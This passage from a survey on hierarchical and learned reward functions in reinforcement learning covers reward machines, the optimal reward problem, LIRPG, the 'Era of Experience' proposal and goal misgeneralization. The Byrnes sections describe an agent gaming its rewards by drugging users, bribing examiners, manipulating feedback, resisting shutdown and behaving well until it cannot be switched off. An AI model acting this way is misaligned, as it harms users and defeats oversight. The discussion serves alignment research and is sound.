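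Most of these methods have two levels, but *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) allows more. A reward machine is a diagram of the events that a task requires and the order they must come in. In this paper, one machine can call another, as a program calls a subroutine. For example, to make a cake in the paper's grid world, the agent needs batter, milk and sugar. The machine for the cake calls one for milk and sugar, which calls one for a bucket of milk, which calls one for the bucket. Each call is a subtask that the agent can solve separately and reuse elsewhere.

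The agent can also learn the machines from its own experience, starting with simple tasks and using them to explore harder ones. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that this was feasible in cases where learning one large machine for the whole task was not. The result is a hierarchy with four layers, each of which serves another. However, the researchers provided the list of tasks, a reward for completing each, and the vocabulary of events. For example, making a bucket became a sub-objective of making a cake because the bucket was already on the list of tasks.

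Some methods let an outer learning process choose the subgoals. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a problem's structure can take more experience and computation than solving the problem without a hierarchy. The effort is worthwhile if the agent can reuse what it finds across many tasks or draw on existing knowledge, such as recorded behaviour. They also say that researchers still have no clear account of what makes a structure good.

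### Subgoals inside a trained sequence model

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues found usable subgoals in a network that had not been trained to have any (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, 2025). They used sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence, as large language models do with text. These models predicted the next action of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. Some agents moved through a grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The training data contained no rewards or subgoal labels.

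The researchers then examined the activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. In the grid world, a simple linear classifier could read off which location the expert was heading for, and it became more certain as the expert moved. To test whether these activations affected behaviour, they trained a small controller for each location. Each controller changed the activations $e_t$ in the middle of the network by adding a linear function of them:

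$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + U_t e_t.$$

Switching on the controller for blue made the model walk to blue. By switching on controllers in the right order, the researchers got the model to complete longer sequences than it had encountered, in new combinations, without retraining it.

These controllers needed labels, so the next step was to do without them. A second network, the metacontroller, learned to produce the controllers from recorded behaviour alone. At each step it formed a candidate code $\tilde z_t$ for a controller and mixed it with the code already in use:

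$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}.$$

The model keeps the same controller when $\beta_t$ is close to 0 and switches to a new one when it is close to 1, so $\beta_t$ works like an option's stopping rule. After training, $\beta_t$ stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped to 1 almost exactly when the expert turned to a new location, although training did not reward the model for switching rarely.

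This worked only when the researchers froze the sequence model first. If both networks learned together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the very beginning.

Finally, Kobayashi and colleagues gave the model new tasks with a single reward for completing a whole sequence. Choosing one action at a time, it had about a one-in-a-million chance of success. GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models with reinforcement learning, made no progress in a million episodes. CompILE, an earlier method that discovers subtasks from recorded behaviour, also failed. When the agent instead learned which controller to use next, an approach they call internal RL, it reached a high success rate. It had far fewer decisions to make, and almost any choice took it to one of the coloured locations.

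Kobayashi and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple and controlled. They built the tasks from coloured locations, which gave the model a well-defined set of subgoals to find, and language or science may not divide up so neatly. The subgoals also came from the experts, whose destinations the model had learned to infer. The base reward was used only at the end, to select an order for destinations that the agent could already reach.

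## Learning the reward function itself

An agent's sub-objectives can come from a designer, the layout of the environment or recordings of experts. They can also come from a learned reward function. To find one, an outer learning process tries out reward functions, trains an agent on each, and keeps the one whose agent earns the most base reward.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this search a precise form. They start from evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success but equips them with rewards for other things, such as eating. Their framework has a learning agent $A$, a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions it could learn from, a range of environments, and a fitness measure $F$ that scores the agent's whole life. They define the optimal reward function in words. In symbols, it is

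$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

Here $E$ is an environment drawn at random, and $h$ is the history that results when the agent learns in $E$ from the reward $r$. The agent never has to observe $F$. For an artificial agent, $F$ can be the total base reward.

An agent's value function reflects facts about its own environment, such as where the food store is, while the search finds what many environments have in common, such as the fact that keys lead to food. A new agent benefits from that fact through its reward function, but it still has to find the store.

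Singh and colleagues tested this in a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step and then the food escaped, so the agent had to eat immediately. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent's fitness was the number of meals it ate. The agents used Q-learning. The researchers tried more than 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a reward to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes.

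In one version, each agent lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food for the first 10,000. The best reward function was:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 |
| Hungry, anything else | −0.05 |

During the first half of its life the agent was always hungry, and it could reduce its penalty only by opening boxes, by 0.04 each time. By the time food appeared, the agent had practised opening boxes for 10,000 steps, and it ate at a nearly constant rate from then on. Singh and colleagues compared it with agents whose reward depended only on whether they had just eaten. Those agents had no reason to open boxes until there was food in them, and had to learn afterwards that opening a box leads to a meal.

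This partly solves the problem of the twenty switches, where a learning process that has only had failures can't recognize progress. The search used results from other lives in which food appeared later on, so it could reward progress in a life that had not yet contained any. But the reward function stays fixed throughout each life, so the agent would go on opening empty boxes if the food never arrived.

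Another experiment put food and water in different corners, and an agent could not eat while thirsty. Fitness counted only eating, but every reward function that did better than the best food-only reward also penalized thirst. The search had found a sub-objective, since water was useful only because it let the agent eat.

For a hungry agent, an extra penalty of 0.04 per step for thirst worked best, and only a narrow range of penalties helped at all. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives, but those agents ate too rarely. They had the same problem as the agent that holds its key forever. The search rejected these reward functions because it scored them by how many meals the agents ate.

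These searches were exhaustive, which is possible only with a small set of candidates. The researchers also decided which features the reward could depend on. A search over rewards for hunger and thirst can show that water matters, but only because thirst was already among those features.

### Why a limited agent can gain from a different reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that giving an agent a reward different from the base reward helps because real agents plan only a few steps ahead, remember only part of what they have observed, or use an inaccurate model of their surroundings. If an agent could always find the best behaviour for any reward, the designer could give it the base reward.

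For an agent with a fixed design, the best reward is again the one that leads it to earn the most base reward. If the candidates include the base reward, the best candidate can't do worse than the base reward, apart from errors in the search. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that in many environments the best candidate does strictly better when the agent is limited, and that this advantage disappears when the agent is not limited.

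Their first experiment varied the limit directly. A simulated bird in a grid of nine squares searched for worms at the ends of three corridors. It could see the whole grid but planned only $d$ steps ahead, and finding a worm sometimes required looking eight steps ahead. When no worm was within its planning range, the base reward gave it no reason to prefer one move over another.

The researchers added a reward feature for actions the bird had not taken recently. If it last took a given action in its current state $c$ steps ago, the feature was $1 - 1/c$. An action taken one step ago scored 0 and one taken ten steps ago scored 0.9, so the bird explored systematically. The search chose the weights on this feature and on food separately for each planning depth.

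With $d = 0$ the bird did not plan, so no reward could help it. With $d = 8$ or more, the base reward was already optimal. In between, the learned reward helped greatly, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

In the second experiment, the bird could plan without limit but could see a worm only when it was on the same square. With only the base reward, it averaged fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random averaged about 1,200. With the best learned reward and the same memory and model, it averaged about 14,900. An agent that kept track of where worms might be averaged about 23,100.

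Sorg and colleagues also tested whether a learned reward remains useful in a different environment. In the Dark Room grid, the agent could not tell two squares apart. In the Windy grid, a fan blew the agent away from the worm. Both grids violated assumptions in the agent's model, and the efficient solution in both was to go around the affected area. The candidate rewards could depend on food, on how inaccurate the agent's model had recently been, and on how rarely the agent had tried an action. The best rewards penalized inaccuracy, so the agent avoided places it could not predict.

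| Reward the agent trained on | Worms per step in Dark Room | Worms per step in Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best reward for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best agent that goes around | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each reward did almost as well in the other environment as in its own, which is evidence that learned rewards can transfer. However, the two grids were similar, and Sorg and colleagues call the result small and preliminary.

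The standard in the optimal reward problem is the behaviour that a particular agent reaches in the time it has, whereas faithfulness concerns the best possible behaviour under a reward. If the lives in the search are short, a bonus for holding keys could win because it gets agents to their first meal sooner, even if an agent that lived longer would discover that holding the key forever brings more total reward.

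A learned reward can therefore become harmful when it is used with a more capable agent or when the same agent trains for longer. Its usefulness depends partly on the agent's weaknesses that it was correcting. The searches above don't measure this risk, because they tested each reward with the same kind of agent they selected it for.

### Two loops in one agent

When the reward is a neural network with thousands of parameters, it is better to calculate which direction to change each parameter, because trying every reward function is infeasible. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, did this for agents that plan by looking ahead. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to agents that learn a policy.

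Their algorithm is called LIRPG, for "learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient". It has a policy with parameters $\theta$ and a learned reward $r_\eta(s,a)$ with parameters $\eta$. The policy trains on $r_E + \lambda r_\eta$, where $r_E$ is the base reward and $\lambda$ is a weight. Let $J_E$ be the expected base return and $J_{E+I}$ the expected return with the learned reward included. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

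1. The agent acts for a while with its current policy and records what happens.
2. The inner loop changes the policy in the direction that increases the combined return, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_{E+I}(\theta).$$

3. The algorithm estimates how a further small change to the new policy would affect the base return alone. This is $\nabla_{\theta'} J_E(\theta')$.
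4. It calculates how the new policy would have differed if the learned reward had been slightly different. This is $\nabla_\eta \theta'$.
5. The outer loop multiplies the two and changes the learned reward accordingly, with step size $\beta$:

$$\eta' = \eta + \beta\,\nabla_{\theta'} J_E(\theta')\,\nabla_\eta\theta'.$$

The fourth step is possible because the inner update is itself a formula that contains $r_\eta$. For the action at step $t$,

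$$\nabla_\eta\theta' = \alpha\lambda \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\,\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely. The sum includes rewards from later time steps, so a learned reward for picking up a key also strengthens the search that came before it. In principle, the third step needs new experience collected with the new policy, but Zheng and colleagues reuse the old experience and correct for the difference between the two policies.

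A single decision shows how the pieces combine. Suppose an agent with a key is equally likely to open the store, for a base return of 20, or to hold the key, for a base return of $-1$. The parameter $\theta$ is the log-odds of opening, with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1$. If the agent opens the store, then:

- One more unit of learned reward for opening would have increased $\theta'$ by $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$.
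- The estimated effect of $\theta'$ on the base return is about $20 \times 0.5 = 10$ per unit.
- The product is 0.05, so the outer loop raises the learned reward for opening by $0.05\beta$.

If the agent holds the key instead, the same calculation gives about $-0.0025$, and the learned reward for holding it goes down. The outer loop thus adjusts each learned reward according to how that reward changed the policy and what the policy then earned, a link that Moyo's second network lacks.

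LIRPG can't help if every attempt earns a base return of 0, because the estimate in the third step is then 0 and the learned reward does not change. In the store with twenty switches, failed attempts bring only the penalty for holding the key, so the outer loop would learn to discourage holding it.

Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps for each game. The agents with a learned reward beat those with only the game score on all 15 games, and by more than ten per cent on nine. They also beat agents that received a small constant bonus for staying alive on 13 of the 15. However, the researchers reported the best of several LIRPG settings for each game but kept the standard agent at its default settings, which probably makes the advantage look larger than it is.

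In their second set of tests, which they did not tune to each task, simulated robots had to learn to move but received the base reward only once every 20 steps, as a lump sum. Over ten runs per task, the learned reward significantly improved results for four of the five robots and worsened results for the fifth, Ant.

In a further test, the policy trained on the learned reward alone. It performed about as well as with both rewards on three robots, worse on one and better on one. A constant bonus for staying alive could not have produced these results because it does not reward moving forward, so the learned reward contained information about the task.

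In the Atari games, Zheng and colleagues found that the learned reward for an action usually varied with the situation, so it was more than a fixed preference for certain actions. But they did not identify a specific target, such as a key, that the agent was rewarded for reaching, so their results don't show that the reward contained sub-objectives.

### Rewards for a whole lifetime

LIRPG looks only one policy update ahead and learns the reward during a single training run. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, return to the original idea of judging a reward by an agent's whole life. A lifetime consists of many episodes. At the start of each lifetime, the agent receives a new random policy and a new task, and only the reward function carries over from one lifetime to the next. The outer loop maximizes

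$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r_{t+1}\right],$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the base reward and $T$ is the length of the lifetime. The agent itself trains only on the learned reward.

The reward function is a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. It takes in everything that has happened in the agent's life so far, including the base rewards. Tracing a reward's effect through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so the method traces it through a limited number and uses a second network to estimate how much base reward the agent will earn in the rest of its lifetime.

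One of their tests, Key-Box, is close to the key-and-store problem. The agent had to collect a key before it could open any of three boxes. The key had a base reward of 0. The boxes' values were random in each lifetime, with A between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The positions of the agent, the key and the boxes changed every episode, which gave more than three billion possible states.

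Agents that trained on the base reward did not learn to open any box. With the learned reward, new agents explored almost as well as possible. The reward function had captured that the key comes first, which was true in every lifetime. In a similar test without the key, the learned reward first encouraged agents to try boxes A and C, then to return to the better one, and it penalized visits to B throughout. Trying box A can bring a loss in one episode but help in later ones, so the reward had to account for more than a single episode.

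This is the best evidence so far that an outer process can learn to reward a means to an end. The network could learn to reward getting a key because agents in earlier lifetimes had sometimes opened boxes. But some of what the network does is better described as memory, because it records which boxes the agent has tried and what they contained, and the agent's policy can't carry that information between episodes. When Zheng and colleagues removed the network's access to the past, results were much worse.

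They also compared the method with two that transfer a policy instead of a reward. RL², which trains a policy with a memory across many lifetimes, did better than the learned reward when nothing about the agent changed. Its policy had already learned to walk around the grid, while an agent given only a learned reward starts from random behaviour. MAML, which trains a policy that can adapt quickly to a new task, did worse than the learned reward.

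The learned reward worked better than policy transfer when the agent itself changed. Zheng and colleagues swapped the effects of left and right and of up and down, and in another test added four diagonal moves. The reward still trained new agents successfully, because it depended on what happened and not on which action caused it. Both policy-transfer methods did poorly after the swap, because their policies relied on the actions' old effects. The learned reward also worked for agents that used Q-learning, although the researchers had developed it with a different algorithm.

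Zheng and colleagues conclude that a reward captures "what" an agent should achieve and a policy captures "how", but they don't claim that rewards are generally a better place to store knowledge. A sub-reward for keys is therefore most useful when the agents that inherit it will have different bodies, actions or learning rules. If these will be the same, copying the policy is more efficient.

The learned reward could also adapt to change, within limits. In a test where two boxes exchanged values every 250 episodes, the network began penalizing the agent for choosing the box it currently preferred a few episodes before each exchange. This made the agent's choices more varied, and it recovered quickly. The network could anticipate the exchanges because they had occurred in every lifetime it trained on. It would have no such basis for anticipating a new lock that made all keys useless if no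 earlier lifetime had included one.

### From one learned reward to layers

All these methods produce a single reward function, which may reward both keys and food but doesn't separate them into layers that an agent could reuse. *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (Veeriah et al., 2021) adds this separation by giving each option its own learned reward and stopping rule, which together define a subgoal. A manager chooses among the options and ordinary actions to maximize the base reward. An outer loop like LIRPG's then adjusts the rewards and stopping rules to make the options more useful to the manager.

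This approach resembles feudal reinforcement learning, but no designer has to list the commands. It worked in grid worlds and three-dimensional mazes, where the options also helped a new manager learn unfamiliar tasks faster. The base reward shapes the sub-rewards, which in turn shape the options. However, there is only one layer of subgoals, and Moyo hopes for sub-rewards that serve other sub-rewards.

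More layers could make the outer loop's task harder, because a sub-reward far from the base reward has little effect on it. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation of evolution in which agents inherited reward functions with random changes, without any explicit search. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food, and evolution stopped when food was too plentiful. Selection seems to preserve a reward only to the extent that it affects survival. A sub-reward in a high layer might drift for the same reason, although the simulation did not test layered rewards.

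Language models can also generate candidate rewards. In Qian and colleagues' method, GPT-4o wrote the candidates and the task reward was used to filter them, which makes the method a small version of the optimal reward problem. A language model has already learned that keys open doors, so it can suggest a sub-reward for keys before any agent has found food. The agent has not derived this sub-objective from its base reward, but training can still test whether it helps.

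### User feedback above measured signals

In all of these experiments, a simulator calculates the base reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, who both worked on *Reward is enough*, propose using the same two-level structure for assistants that work with people. They describe it in about a page, as one possible approach, and report no experiments on it.

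The proposal has these parts:

- A user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness" or "help me learn Spanish".
- A neural network selects and combines measured signals into a reward. For fitness, these could be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For Spanish, the signal could be exam results.
- The agent learns to maximize this reward.
- The user reports how satisfied they are, and the system uses these reports to adjust the network.

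Silver and Sutton call user feedback the "top-level goal". It serves as the base reward here because the system evaluates everything else against it, and the combination of measured signals is a learned sub-reward. In a footnote, they add that the feedback can also be seen as the agent's only real reward, which the agent maximizes by constructing an intrinsic reward. This second view is the optimal reward problem with a person supplying the fitness measure.

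Silver and Sutton point out that today's language models mostly learn from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy whose value its judges don't recognize. The proposal is attractive because heart rate and exam results measure what happened after the advice, so rewards based on them could favor good advice that an expert would have rejected.

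The structure also uses people's time efficiently. A user might give feedback once a week, while a fitness tracker produces data all day. The tracker's signals give the agent enough information to learn from, and the user's occasional reports keep those signals aligned with what the user wants. Zheng and colleagues' results with robots that received their base reward only once every 20 steps suggest that a learned reward can help fill such gaps.

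The most important argument for safety is that the reward can be corrected. A fixed reward stays wrong if the designer made a mistake. Silver and Sutton use the example of an agent that turns everything on Earth into paperclips because its only goal is to make them. With their approach, people would show concern long before that happened, and the system would change the reward. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone exploiting them.

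Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this gives "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also accept that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act for long periods to achieve long-term goals.

### Gaming the signals and the feedback

Byrnes doubts that a simple reward would make an agent care about people. In his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees that powerful AI will probably come from this kind of reinforcement learning but expects the plan for its rewards to fail.

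He begins with specification gaming, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, the agent could drug the user. An agent with five years to maximize a Spanish exam result could steal money to hire tutors or bribe the examiner. It could also force the user to exercise and prevent them from switching it off.

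Silver and Sutton would answer that the user will object and the system will then change the reward. Byrnes considers a system like this, which adjusts the weights on a hundred measured signals when a user presses "good" or "bad". He calls the set of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a sophisticated way of choosing between combinations of weights doesn't help if every combination leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous.

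This argument depends on the claim that every combination is bad, which Byrnes supports with examples but doesn't prove. Whether the claim is true depends on what the agent can do. An assistant that can only send messages can't drug anyone or take away a tracker. Some combinations of heart rate, sleep and steps would probably make it a decent fitness coach, and feedback could help find them. The claim is much more plausible for agents that can act freely in the world and plan over years, which are the agents Silver and Sutton have in mind.

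Byrnes also objects that an agent whose real reward is user satisfaction, as in Silver and Sutton's footnote, could earn more reward by forcing or manipulating the user into giving positive reports. Penalizing signs of distress would not solve this, because the agent could suppress those signs.

The two-level version is less safe than it first seems, because the outer loop still maximizes praise even though the agent maximizes heart rate and sleep. If one set of weights produced an agent that pressured users into saying they were happy, the outer loop would count those weights as an improvement and keep them. In the experiments with boxes and keys, the agents could not alter the count of meals or the value of a box. All the evidence that learned rewards work therefore comes from cases where the agent could not tamper with the base reward.

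Silver gave a partial answer on a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would change course as soon as its paperclips began to cause people distress. He added that he did not want to claim "that we have the answers" and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes responds that Silver is aware of specification gaming but that his answer does not solve it, since somebody still has to write down what counts as well-being or distress.

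They mainly disagree about whether correction will keep working as agents improve. Byrnes agrees that it works today. Researchers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again, and he expects this to produce impressive results for some time. The trouble begins when an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. If it is pursuing a goal its designers would object to, it will look for ways to avoid their intervention. It might behave well until it can no longer be switched off. The paperclip example assumes that people notice the problem while they can still stop it.

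One possible remedy is to reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes thinks this might remove the incentive for elaborate schemes but would also remove the agent's ability to make useful long-term plans, which is a large part of what Silver and Sutton want. He believes a suitable reward function probably exists, but says nobody knows what it is.

Sorg and colleagues' conjecture is a reason to doubt the proposal for very capable agents. If learned rewards help because agents are limited, they should help less as agents become more capable, while any mistakes in them become easier to exploit. A perfect planner would need no intermediate reward for heart rate or sleep, so the outcome would depend entirely on whether the user's feedback was worth maximizing. Byrnes adds that even with a good reward function, the agent's learned values can differ from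 it in new situations, a problem known as goal misgeneralization.

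## Whether a trained agent adopts the hierarchy as its goals

A reward hierarchy is a set of formulas or networks in the training program that calculate a number after each action. The designer can delete all of them once training ends, leaving only the trained agent, usually a neural network that turns observations into actions. The agent may go on fetching keys and opening stores, but this behavior alone doesn't show whether it fetches the keys in order to get food.

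Suppose that throughout training the lock worked, keys were scarce and a positive reward came only with food. Agents with quite different goals could then behave in the same way, and an experimenter would have to change something to tell them apart:

| What the agent pursues | Keys become plentiful | The agent learns that food is worthless | A button gives the reward without food |
|---|---|---|---|
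| Food, with keys as a means | Takes the keys it needs | Stops fetching keys | Opens the store |
| Keys for their own sake | Takes every key | Keeps fetching keys | Fetches keys |
| Reward itself | Takes the keys it needs | Stops fetching keys | Presses the button |

A real agent may also pursue several of these at once, or have habits that no single goal explains.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

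Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward usually won't be a trained agent's main goal, even though textbooks describe reinforcement learning as maximizing reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. An agent that pressed the button and ignored the store would be an example.

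His argument rests on what reward does during training. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO change the policy's parameters $\theta$ after an action by roughly

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $A_t$ measures how much better the result was than expected. Reward enters only through $A_t$, which determines how much more or less likely the action becomes. The policy network doesn't normally receive the reward as an input, so it will behave the same after someone deletes the reward function.

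Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a bin. At those moments the network is processing information about trash and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. The AI may later work out that the button causes this strengthening, but it has no reason to press the button, because doing so would only make it more likely to press it again, and nothing in its training has made it seek that.

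This matters for layered goals because $A_t$ is a single number. It might be 9.9 for finding a key because the designer added a sub-reward or because the agent's value function predicts food, and the policy update is the same in both cases. The update does not encode that keys are valuable only as a means to food. The policy can learn this only from situations in which the agent gets a key without food or food without a key.

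Some people object that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as their goal. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for whatever always accompanies it. If the only red object in training is the one that gives reward, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much as one that seeks reward.

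Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will find the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that if these theorems applied to people, learning could force anyone to cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. The theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent does, since an AI that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Turner does expect intelligent agents to have some weaker desire for reward, and he thinks some people want reward for its own sake. He also allows that training on many different tasks could reinforce thoughts about reward, because skills specific to one task help only on that task. When he wrote the essay, he had not analysed agents built from pretrained language models. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent learns a policy without an explicit model of its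 environment. The essay makes a good case that training on reward doesn't automatically produce an agent that seeks reward, but it reports no experiments and doesn't show how often training will produce such an agent.

### Agents that plan with a learned value function

Byrnes considers a different kind of agent, a brain-like one that nobody has built yet. In *The technical alignment problem* (last revised in January 2026), the agent thinks of possible plans and carries out those that its learned value function rates highly. The reward function produces a reward after the agent has acted, which corrects the value function for next time, but it doesn't rate the plans themselves.

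Training therefore pushes this agent's goals towards the reward, but many value functions fit the same history of rewards. Suppose an agent has never held more than one key, and its value estimate goes up by 12 when it gets one. The rules "12 for each key" and "12 for having a key" fit its experience equally well. With five keys, the first rule gives 60 and the second gives 12. An agent that plans by the first rule will keep collecting keys after it has one.

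Byrnes gives the example of an agent that receives a negative reward for lying. It may learn to avoid lying or only to avoid getting caught. A value function that favours the reward signal itself also fits any history. He expects the worst errors when an agent has a new idea, because it can rate the idea only by its resemblance to things it has already experienced.

Byrnes's clearest example of a value function that departs from reward comes from human behavior. In *Reward Function Design*, he notes that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would be very rewarding, but their value function rates the plan of taking it as bad, so they don't take it. Some people with an addiction also take a medicine such as naltrexone, which in effect edits their reward function to agree with their values.

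Turner and Byrnes agree that an agent can be trained on a reward without pursuing it, but they differ over what more training does. Turner expects that if an agent already values tidying up, more training will reinforce that value. Byrnes expects it to fit the agent's motivations to the reward function too well, including the function's mistakes. Stopping the updates early would limit this, but the agent's goals would then depend on the path its training happened to take. Byrnes sees a dilemma, because a value function that predicted reward perfectly would rate hacking the reward signal very highly, and one that predicted it imperfectly could misjudge other plans.

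Their accounts don't directly contradict each other, because Turner's restricted claim is about agents without a built-in planner. This difference in design matters a lot for layered goals, because a planner can re-evaluate whether a key leads to anything valuable, while a policy without one has only the tendencies it learned in training.

### Why a means is likely to become a goal

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, offer a rule for predicting which goals an agent will learn. All else being equal, they expect it to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. They have in mind large networks that first learn to predict data and then go through reinforcement learning on human feedback, and they describe several ways in which an unwanted goal could meet this condition:

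- The reward may be wrong in the same way across many tasks. If supervisors often reward answers because of their own false beliefs, an agent could learn the goal of being convincing.
- The agent may fixate on the mechanism that delivers the reward, for example on the number a supervisor records.
- A feature of the environment may accompany reward without being what the designer wanted. Many tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them.

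Sub-objectives are especially prone to the last of these. A key that opens a food store in one place, a water tank in another and a tool shed in a third is correlated with reward in all three, while food is correlated with it in only one. The best reason to learn a sub-reward is that it can be reused in new places, and by Ngo and colleagues' rule, this reusability also makes it a likely candidate for a goal in its own right.

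Nothing correlates with reward better than reward itself, so the rule taken alone would favour the reward-seeking agents that Turner thinks unlikely. Turner answers that anything that always accompanies reward in training correlates with it just as well, so correlation alone can't determine which goal the agent learns. The outcome must then depend on other influences, such as which goal is simpler for the network to represent or which comes up earlier in training. Ngo and colleagues present their rule as a heuristic in a position paper, and it gives no way to weigh these influences.

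A high training score is weak evidence about an agent's goals. An agent that understood its situation and planned far ahead might earn high reward because it predicted that low reward would lead to changes in its goals.

### The keys-and-chests experiment

Matthew Barnett proposed a simple test in 2019 of whether a means can turn into a goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) carried it out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted a maze game from Procgen, a collection of video games whose levels a program generates. The maze contained keys and chests. The agent picked up any key it touched, and when it reached a chest while carrying a key, the chest opened and used up one key. The agent received a reward for each chest it opened and nothing for keys.

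The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels reversed that ratio. The agent learned from screen pixels using PPO, over 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, and did no further learning during the test.

In the test, the agent detoured to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

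They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent can still find its way through the maze in the new situation, but it uses that skill to pursue something other than what earned reward. The reward function was not at fault, since it scored only the end, yet the agent treated the means as an end too. This differs from the case in Marklund and colleagues' theorem, where the reward itself scores a means as if it were an end.

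Keys were scarce in training, so each one could open a chest and an agent lost nothing by taking every key it saw. Langosco and colleagues also suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour in words and plot the average return, which was much lower in the test than in training, but they don't count the surplus keys the agent collected. Part of the drop in return could reflect how much reward was available, since the scarcer of keys and chests limits how many chests an agent can open. Collecting surplus keys also reduces the return only slightly. With their discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 50 steps lowers the value of a chest by about 5 per cent. The agent lost much more reward when it neglected the chests altogether.

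It is also a matter of interpretation that the agent had a goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal criterion, which compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ through the environment:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first sum is the probability of the path if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, averaged over the candidates with weights $\eta(R)$. The second is the probability of the path if it came from a "device", a policy $d$ that maps observations to actions without pursuing a goal. By this criterion, goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent explanation fits better on average but the reward is low. In a small grid, the criterion correctly separated paths to an outdated goal from aimless ones. But the researchers had generated those paths themselves, and the calculation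 is impractical for larger environments. They did not apply the criterion to keys and chests.

Their experiments on CoinRun, another Procgen game, show that a value function can be a poor guide to an agent's goals. The agent runs through a level to reach a coin, which in training always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right. Its value network gave high estimates near the end wall whether or not there was a coin. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to go right, while the value network had learned to favour the wall rather than the coin.

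### How often the goals must come apart

Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later went for coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent using another method generalized correctly after further learning in the test levels without reward information.

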